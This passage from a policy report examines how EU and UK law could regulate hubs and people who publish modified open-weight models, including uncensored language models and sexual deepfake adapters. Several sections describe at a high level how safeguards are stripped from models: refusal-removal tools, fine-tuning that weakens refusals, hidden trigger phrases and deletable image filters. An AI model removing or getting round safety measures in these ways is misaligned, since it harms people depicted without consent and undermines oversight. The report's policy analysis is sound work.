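Hubs appeal to regulators because a few sites hold most public derivatives, and a small share of the files on those sites gets nearly all the downloads. A hub can also act against a pseudonymous uploader without knowing who they are, which would be difficult for a court.

Copying is easy, however. Company C's 13.5-gigabyte file takes about 18 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and anyone who has it can upload it to another site or share it through a peer-to-peer network, where users download pieces from one another instead of from a central server. Meta's first LLaMA model spread through such a network in March 2023, about a week after the company began offering it only to approved researchers. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and users soon had other copies available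 there.

Deleting B's variant would also leave C's quantised copy and D's merge online. A hub can block exact re-uploads by storing a digital fingerprint of each deleted file, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. Comparing the weights would work better, and the hub is well placed to do this because it holds all the files. The hub would easily find C's copy this way, and could find D's merge if it also had the merge's second parent model.

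WYSU quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removal tool Heretic and is working to keep it available if platforms take down uncensored models. With such a tool, a user who can't find a copy of B's variant can download A's ordinary model, which no hub has any reason to remove, and make the same change at home. Removing variants therefore works best when a replacement is hard to make or requires material that few people have. An adapter that depicts a private individual could reappear only if someone else had a copy of it or photographs of her, so deleting it could help her.

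Moderators have trouble telling what a weight file does. Its publisher may describe it misleadingly, and tests may miss bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase. Automatic screening would produce many false alarms. Hugging Face gained about 2,400 models a day in the first seven months of 2026. If 0.5 per cent of these broke the rules, and a classifier caught 95 per cent of the violations while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the other models, it would flag about 59 models a day, of which only 11 would be violations.

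Automatic deletion would therefore remove four lawful models for every unlawful one. But if each flagged model took 20 minutes to review, moderators would need about 20 hours a day in total, which Hugging Face could afford. The sensible course is for software to flag models and for moderators to decide which ones to remove.

Removing too many models also hinders research. The studies that measured how uncensored variants behave depended on downloading them, and security companies use such models to test their own systems. Gating these models would often be better than deleting them, because researchers could still apply for access, while casual users would face a delay and have to identify themselves. Gating is not enough for an adapter that makes sexual images of a real woman without her consent, because anyone who filled in a form could still get it.

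### Lighter duties for hubs

Shultz and colleagues propose due-diligence duties for hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars. They also want "failure to prevent" liability, modelled on British law, under which a company is liable for certain wrongdoing unless it had reasonable procedures to stop it. This would give hosts a reason to act before a victim complains, but a cautious company might delete anything doubtful to show that its procedures were strict.

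Their evidence comes from websites that publish or offer deepfakes, not from model hubs. They searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Only eight of them, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The others were linked more loosely, such as by pages that advertised an undressing tool beside their biography. They also conclude that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, so duties on large hubs would reach only part of the supply.

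Narrower duties would make derivatives easier to trace without asking hubs to decide which ones are lawful. The simplest is a compulsory ancestry field, in which uploaders would name a model's base models or declare that they had trained it from scratch. The hub would check the answer by comparing the weights with those of popular models of the same architecture. The form could also ask whether the modifier had removed or weakened refusals. Company E would then learn something about B's change that the AI Act does not require B to disclose. Most honest uploaders could fill in the form in about a minute, but anyone who lied about a model's ancestry would have to disguise its weights to pass the check.

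Requiring verified identity would be more intrusive. The DSA already requires online marketplaces to collect the names, addresses and registration details of businesses that sell to consumers. Lawmakers could extend this to anyone whose models pass a download threshold. Published download counts are too easy to inflate for this purpose, but the hub could count distinct users privately. It could also keep the publisher's name confidential unless an authority made a lawful request, which would protect security researchers and others with good reasons for using a pseudonym. Verification would help most with Company C's role, since a few accounts publish most of the quantised copies that people run at home.

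A stricter rule on repeat offenders would build on the DSA's duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal material. The present rule rarely applies to uncensored language models because few are manifestly illegal. It could work well against prolific publishers of sexual deepfake adapters, but unless platforms verify users, a suspended user can open another account.

Researchers also need better data. AI Forensics had to create its own Spaces to find out what people ask for, because no dataset of real requests existed. A hub could give approved researchers download figures by country, records of deleted repositories and anonymised samples of requests to hosted tools. The DSA requires only the largest platforms to provide such access. Hugging Face (2024) accepted at least part of the case for openness when it suggested that platforms' transparency reports should explain how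 their recommender systems affect moderation.

In the same comments, on the format of DSA reports, Hugging Face objected to making hosts decide whether material is illegal. It noted that what is illegal can differ between EU countries and asked the Commission to keep legal and illegal material in separate categories. It also opposed government regulation of lawful sexual expression on platforms that allow it. These are fair objections to a broad duty to police models, but they hardly apply to an ancestry field, which requires no legal judgement.

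Open-source groups have mostly defended developers and repositories together. In 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others asked EU lawmakers to ensure that sharing open components in public repositories would not trigger the AI Act's full requirements. More recently, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making developers of open models liable for every possible misuse by others would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

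Compliance costs could push smaller hubs out of some markets. In July 2025 Civitai blocked British visitors rather than comply with the UK's Online Safety Act. A duty that only Hugging Face could afford would make its dominance harder to challenge, so any new rules should start with the largest hubs and the tools they run on their own machines.

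## What people who publish modified models can be made responsible for

A hub can remove a modified model, but someone else made it and chose to publish it. The AI Act rarely holds that person responsible, because almost all modifiers use far less computing power than the European Commission's threshold for treating them as providers. Other rules depend on what a tool is for, and can apply to a modifier who used almost no computing power.

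### Who the modifiers are

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed. This includes people who leave the weights unchanged and write software around the model, for example to let it work through a task by itself. Downstream developers can be multinational companies, start-ups, academics or individuals, including people who want to cause harm.

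Companies are the easiest modifiers to find. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Each has a contract and a billing address on file. A company that downloads open weights has neither on file, but it usually publishes under its own name.

Research groups often publish modified models alongside their papers. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A group that uploads its model to a public hub lets anyone use it for any purpose, so it is doubtful that the exemption still applies.

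Volunteers who repackage models, as Company C does, are few but influential. Some are well known under their real names, and others are known only by a pseudonym. Most people who publish sexual deepfake adapters are also anonymous, and they have good reasons to hide their identities.

### When an unpaid upload is commercial

An uploader who is not engaged in a commercial activity is not a provider of a general-purpose model, however much computation they used. The Blue Guide's criteria for commercial activity are the regularity of supply, the kind of product and the supplier's intentions.

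Suppose a volunteer quantises 40 models a week under a pseudonym, charges nothing and accepts tips. The regularity of the releases suggests a business, and so does the product, since companies can use the files as easily as hobbyists can. The volunteer's intentions suggest otherwise, and the Blue Guide does not rank these three criteria.

The volunteer cannot rely much on being a private individual. Earlier guidance treated sales between consumers as generally non-commercial, but the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide dropped that statement. The law firm Cooley (2022) concluded that authorities have more scope to argue that such sales are commercial.

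The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, uses the same phrase about commercial activity but is clearer about money. According to its preamble, accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial, but accepting donations that exceed costs can be. Supplying open-source software that its maker does not monetise is also not commercial.

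Most people who publish celebrity adapters on Civitai, for example, would not be engaged in a commercial activity, because on average their tips barely covered the electricity used for training. Hawkins and colleagues found that tips averaged about four cents per adapter. Training one for 15 minutes on a 450-watt graphics card uses about 0.11 kilowatt-hours, which costs around three cents at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The average may hide a few publishers who earn much more, especially from private commissions.

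If courts read the AI Act in the same way, it would probably not apply to a volunteer who takes small tips, but it would apply to one who uses free models to advertise paid hosting or commissions. This line seems reasonable for paperwork duties, but it is a poor one for preventing harm, because a free adapter that makes fake nudes of a particular woman hurts her as much as a paid one.

Whether publishing a modified model counts as placing it on the market hardly matters at present for the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, because the compute test already excludes nearly everyone who modifies one. It matters more for the Act's outright bans, which also refer to placing on the market.

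### How modifiers can raise the risk

According to Williams and colleagues, a modifier can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards, as Company B did, or by improving its capabilities.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The hospital group that trained A's model on discharge letters could therefore publish a less safe model without knowing it. A rule that covered only deliberate removal of safeguards would miss this case, even though the hospital could detect the problem with a short test.

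Davidson and colleagues studied ways of improving a model's capabilities after its main training. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more training computation the developer would have needed to get the same result. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

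Company A's model took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a fivefold gain would make it match a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A modifier using 1 per cent of A's computation would use 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 3 per cent of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. The law would treat the result as an ordinary model with an insignificant change.

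The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the gains were on particular benchmarks and the models may not improve at other tasks. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts, also leave the weights unchanged. Still, the comparison is a second reason, besides uncensored variants, to doubt that the modifications that matter can be identified by computation.

In 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The evidence on sexual images has since become much stronger, but the evidence on language models is still thin.

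### Three ways to regulate modifiers

A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, update the original developer's documentation, test the modified model, replace any safeguards they removed or report incidents. An authority could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, and well-meaning modifiers would know their legal obligations. Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a company that wants to fit a new part to a certified aircraft must first show how the part affects the whole aircraft, though the requirements are lighter for minor changes.

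This is harder to do for open-weight models than for aircraft, which are few, expensive and registered. Anyone with a laptop and an account can modify a model. Small developers would bear the largest burden relative to their size, and many would ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect anyone to check. A modifier may also know too little about the base model to assess the risk.

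A second approach is to act through the original developer. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could vet customers before allowing modifications, monitor what customers train on, and block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10 per cent of the original training compute. These measures all require the developer to keep control of the weights, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many would be impractical for open models. A developer that publishes its weights can still test modified versions before release and leave a safety margin for later modifications.

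They also point out that a company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent to do. The Commission's guidelines largely close this loophole for EU model duties, because they count work done on the developer's behalf as the developer's own.

The third approach is to pass no new rules for modifications and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. Tort law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, and it costs nothing until harm occurs. But a victim would have to show that the modifier was careless and that the modification caused the injury, with little access to the facts. Even a victim with a strong case may recover nothing from a pseudonymous uploader with no money.

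Williams and colleagues recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance, require original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, and watch for harm from modified models. They recommend direct duties on modifiers only if some could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level despite these measures.

They sketch a test for identifying those modifiers. The base model must already be subject to regulation, and the modifier must either have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on dangerous tasks, and heavy use of computation. They suggest that heavy use could initially mean 10 per cent of the threshold at which the law covers original developers. If that threshold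 is 10^25 operations, heavy use would start at 10^24, or about $1.1 million of computing at the prices assumed earlier.

A modifier who met the test would have to register and then show either that the modified model did not pose an unacceptable risk or that the modifier had reduced the risk enough. A suggested exemption would apply where the original developer had already shown that the model is safe without its safeguards.

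Company B would meet the second part of the test, because it removed A's refusals on purpose. Whether it met the first would depend on which models the government regulated. If the regime covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, B would be free to publish. If A's model were covered, B could comply easily provided A had shown that the model was acceptably safe without refusals. Otherwise B would find it very hard to comply, since it can't confine a file to a restricted environment after publishing it. The proposal would in effect forbid people to publish uncensored variants of a dangerous base model. That rule is defensible, and governments that adopt it should say openly that they are forbidding this.

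C would probably escape responsibility, because it repackaged B's variant and altered no safeguards itself. This is a serious gap, because more people can run C's copy than B's. Lawmakers could close it by extending B's duties to anyone who knowingly republishes an unregistered variant.

### Choosing the few who matter

Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't cover too many people. No single criterion meets all four requirements. The table applies four possible criteria to the examples used so far.

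| Criterion | Modifier it would catch | Modifier it would miss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | A company that retrains a model at great expense | B, who edited the weights in minutes | A modifier can stop just below the limit |
| New capability | Someone who makes a model much better at attacking computers | B, whose change added no abilities | Someone has to test each model after the change |
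| Removal of safeguards | B | C, who only repackaged B's variant | It also catches harmless variants made for writing fiction |
| Reach | C, if its copy becomes popular | The maker of an adapter that depicts one private woman | Nobody knows the reach until after publication |

For language models, the best starting point is to hold people responsible for publishing versions with the safeguards removed. Removing safeguards is the change most closely connected with misuse, it is usually deliberate, and publishers often advertise it. Applied to every model, this rule would cover far too many people, so it should apply only when the base model could do serious damage without its safeguards.

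Download counts are more useful for deciding which publishers an authority should look at first than for deciding who has legal duties. Of the uncensored models that Sokhansanj found, those published by twenty accounts received most of the downloads, and an authority could write to all twenty in an afternoon. But if legal duties depended on download counts, publishers could avoid those duties by spreading their uploads over many accounts.

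Registration need not be expensive. 10a Labs counted about 338 new uncensored originals a month. If an official spent half an hour on each, that would take about 169 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Most would need less time, because their base models would be too weak to matter.

A rule from EU food law could also help. It requires food businesses to be able to name the supplier of each product and the business they passed it on to. A modifier could easily meet the first requirement by naming the base model and describing the change. The second makes no sense for a public release, because a publisher on a hub normally does not know who downloads the file.

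### A ban that depends on purpose

The clearest rule for modified models applies regardless of how much anyone changed them. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material responds to a growing problem. The IWF, a British charity that identifies such material online, found more AI-made child abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

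The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a supplier can break it in two ways. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. An app that advertises undressing women from their photographs is the obvious example, and the one lawmakers mainly had in mind. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, describing systems built to "strip clothes from photographs of real people".

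The second applies to systems with other purposes. The supplier breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training or features make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". A single unusual output is not enough, and a supplier with such safeguards does not break the ban just because a skilled user gets around them.

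The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of the prohibited material. When someone reports a way around them, the supplier must respond, but only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. The preamble mentions open-source releases in this context, so the law does not require developers to recover copies that people have already downloaded.

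The ban on images of adults covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons, and allows images made with the person's explicit consent. A company that sells a tool for making consensual nude images must distribute it in a way that lets users collect and prove that consent. An adult performer who publishes an adapter of her own likeness could hardly do this, since anyone could download the file and combine it with pictures of someone else.

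Users break the ban only if they are "deployers" and use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses a system at home to make nude images of a colleague for himself therefore seems to fall outside the ban, even though the Tech Policy Press article on the political agreement describes the ban as covering users. National criminal law may still apply to him. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm, but does not require them to criminalise making the images in private.

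### A general image model, an adapter and a hub

Suppose a company publishes a general image generator as a package, with the weights, an interface and a filter that blocks nude images of real people. The package is an AI system. If a user can disable the filter by deleting one line of code, the company's legal position depends on whether deleting that line is a "significant technical modification", a phrase the Act doesn't define.

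Significance seems better measured by the effort the user needs, because the phrase describes what stands between an ordinary user and the prohibited result. A removable filter is then weak protection, and the company should also reduce the model's own ability to produce that result, for example by filtering its training data. If significance meant how much the output changed, deleting the filter would be a major modification, and almost any safeguard would be enough, however easy it was to remove.

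The ban would not apply to a company that published only the weights, because weights without an interface are a model and the ban covers systems. The first person to build an application on them would have to add safeguards, and that could be one of the volunteers who run small web applications on Hugging Face. Most of the popular editing models that AI Forensics tested there undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture on request. If they do the same to photographs of real people, applications that run them without a filter probably break the ban.

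An unpaid volunteer could argue that they have not placed anything on the market, because a hobby is not a commercial activity, and have not put the system into service, because their visitors are private individuals, not deployers. A court might reject this argument. In the 2003 data protection case *Lindqvist*, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing information on a website open to everyone is not a purely personal activity. By the same reasoning, someone who runs a public undressing tool as a hobby could be a deployer.

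An adapter that reproduces a named woman's body clearly has the wrong purpose, especially if its page shows nude samples. Under the Act, the supplier's instructions and promotional material help establish a system's intended purpose. Publishers who know this will describe their adapters as portrait tools, as many on Civitai may already have done when the site banned sexual depictions of real people. An authority could then use the second route and argue that nude images are a foreseeable result of loading the adapter into a permissive base model.

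A hub that only stores the adapter does not supply a system, although other laws may require it to remove the file. A hub that runs its own image generator and lets customers choose any adapter does supply one. It knows which adapters it offers, can filter every prompt and output, and can delete an adapter at any time, so it would have no good excuse for lacking safeguards.

### Is an adapter an AI system?

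The case against the adapter's publisher depends on whether the file counts as an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. An adapter does nothing without a base model, and the two together still need software to accept a prompt and produce a picture.

The practical argument for including adapters is that a publisher who names the right base model, recommends the software and supplies the adapter has provided the only part that makes the result harmful. A company that sold an illegal device as a kit could not expect to escape liability just because the buyer had to assemble it. If the ban excludes adapters, it misses the most common kind of deepfake derivative.

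The Act's wording favours the publisher, though. Article 25 lists components and models separately from systems, which suggests that lawmakers knew the difference and chose to ban only systems. Courts are also reluctant to broaden a prohibition that carries heavy fines, here up to €35 million. An adapter is therefore probably not a system unless someone packages it with a base model and an interface.

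The Commission could give its view in guidelines, but its existing guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, from February 2025, do not cover the new bans, according to the information page of Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### The British offence

The United Kingdom has avoided this difficulty for child abuse material. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images or facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so an adapter file qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

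The offence does not require commercial activity or depend on who counts as a provider, so it applies equally to a company, a volunteer and someone who merely keeps the file. It covers an image model only if someone made or adapted the model for the prohibited purpose, so a general model falls outside it even if a criminal could misuse it. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove what an adapter was for, which its training images, name and sample pictures would often show.

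A hub that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Directors and managers can be personally guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

The offence was not yet in force when this year's Act became law on 29 April. Most of the Act starts on dates that ministers set by regulations. In August the official legislation site still marked the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force, and no start date appears to have been announced since.

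A separate offence covers tools that make fake intimate images of adults. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), by the law firm DWF, discusses it among the changes that took effect on 29 June, but also lists further reforms on intimate image abuse as still to come. The Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that both offences apply to individuals as well as companies.

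### Finding the publisher

Authorities can enforce a rule against individuals only if they can find them. Hubs usually hold an email address and connection records, and the Digital Services Act provides for authorities to order online services to hand over information about particular users. That information will identify careless uploaders, but authorities may never find someone who uses a disposable address and hides their connection.

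In the EU, national authorities do most of the supervision. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, the AI Office supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models only where the same company or group made both. A national authority therefore supervises a hobbyist's application built on someone else's model, but member states have been slow to set up their supervision, according to the same preamble.

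Many publishers live outside the EU. The AI Act can still apply to them, but an authority must first show that the upload targets users in the EU, which is hard for a free download. Even then, it would struggle to collect a fine from an individual on another continent. British prosecutors can charge British nationals and companies for making abuse tools abroad, but not foreigners who do so in their own countries.

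Nobody can recover copies that people have already downloaded, or monitor what they do with them. The British offence still covers these copies because possession is a crime, so police who seize a computer for another reason can act on what they find. The EU ban gives authorities no similar power over a private person who keeps a file at home.

A few successful cases against prolific publishers, such as the account that uploaded 975 celebrity adapters to Civitai, could still reduce the supply by removing a lot of material and deterring many other publishers. They would also help hubs, which can delete a file more confidently when a court has ruled that similar ones are illegal.

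### Hobbyists and security researchers

The main objection to rules for modifiers is that they would burden the many people who do nothing wrong. This is a strong argument against imposing duties on everyone who uploads a derivative. A student who had to write technical documentation for a model merged over a weekend would probably stop publishing, and the public would gain almost nothing from the documentation.

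The objection is much weaker against the bans. The EU rule does not stop developers from improving what image generators can do, and people may keep using a poorly protected system for lawful purposes. Someone who publishes an uncensored language model for fiction or for testing computer security breaks neither the EU ban nor the British offence.

Researchers who test image tools face more legal risk. The EU's ban on child abuse material allows for testing where national law provides a defence, and the preamble mentions red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). It mentions no similar exception for images of adults. Researchers can usually avoid the problem by testing with AI-generated faces, as AI Forensics did, or with consenting volunteers.

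British law is stricter. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers can authorise relevant organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. An independent researcher without that permission would risk prosecution for downloading one, even to report it. Requiring permission is reasonable given the material involved, but ministers should make it available to small research groups as well as large charities and companies.

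People who archive models in bulk face a different risk, because a collection of thousands of adapters could contain an illegal one with a misleading name. The British Act gives them a defence, but they must prove that they neither knew what the file was nor had reason to suspect it. Anyone who copies whole sections of a hub would be wise to leave out adapters based on real people and anything that users have reported.
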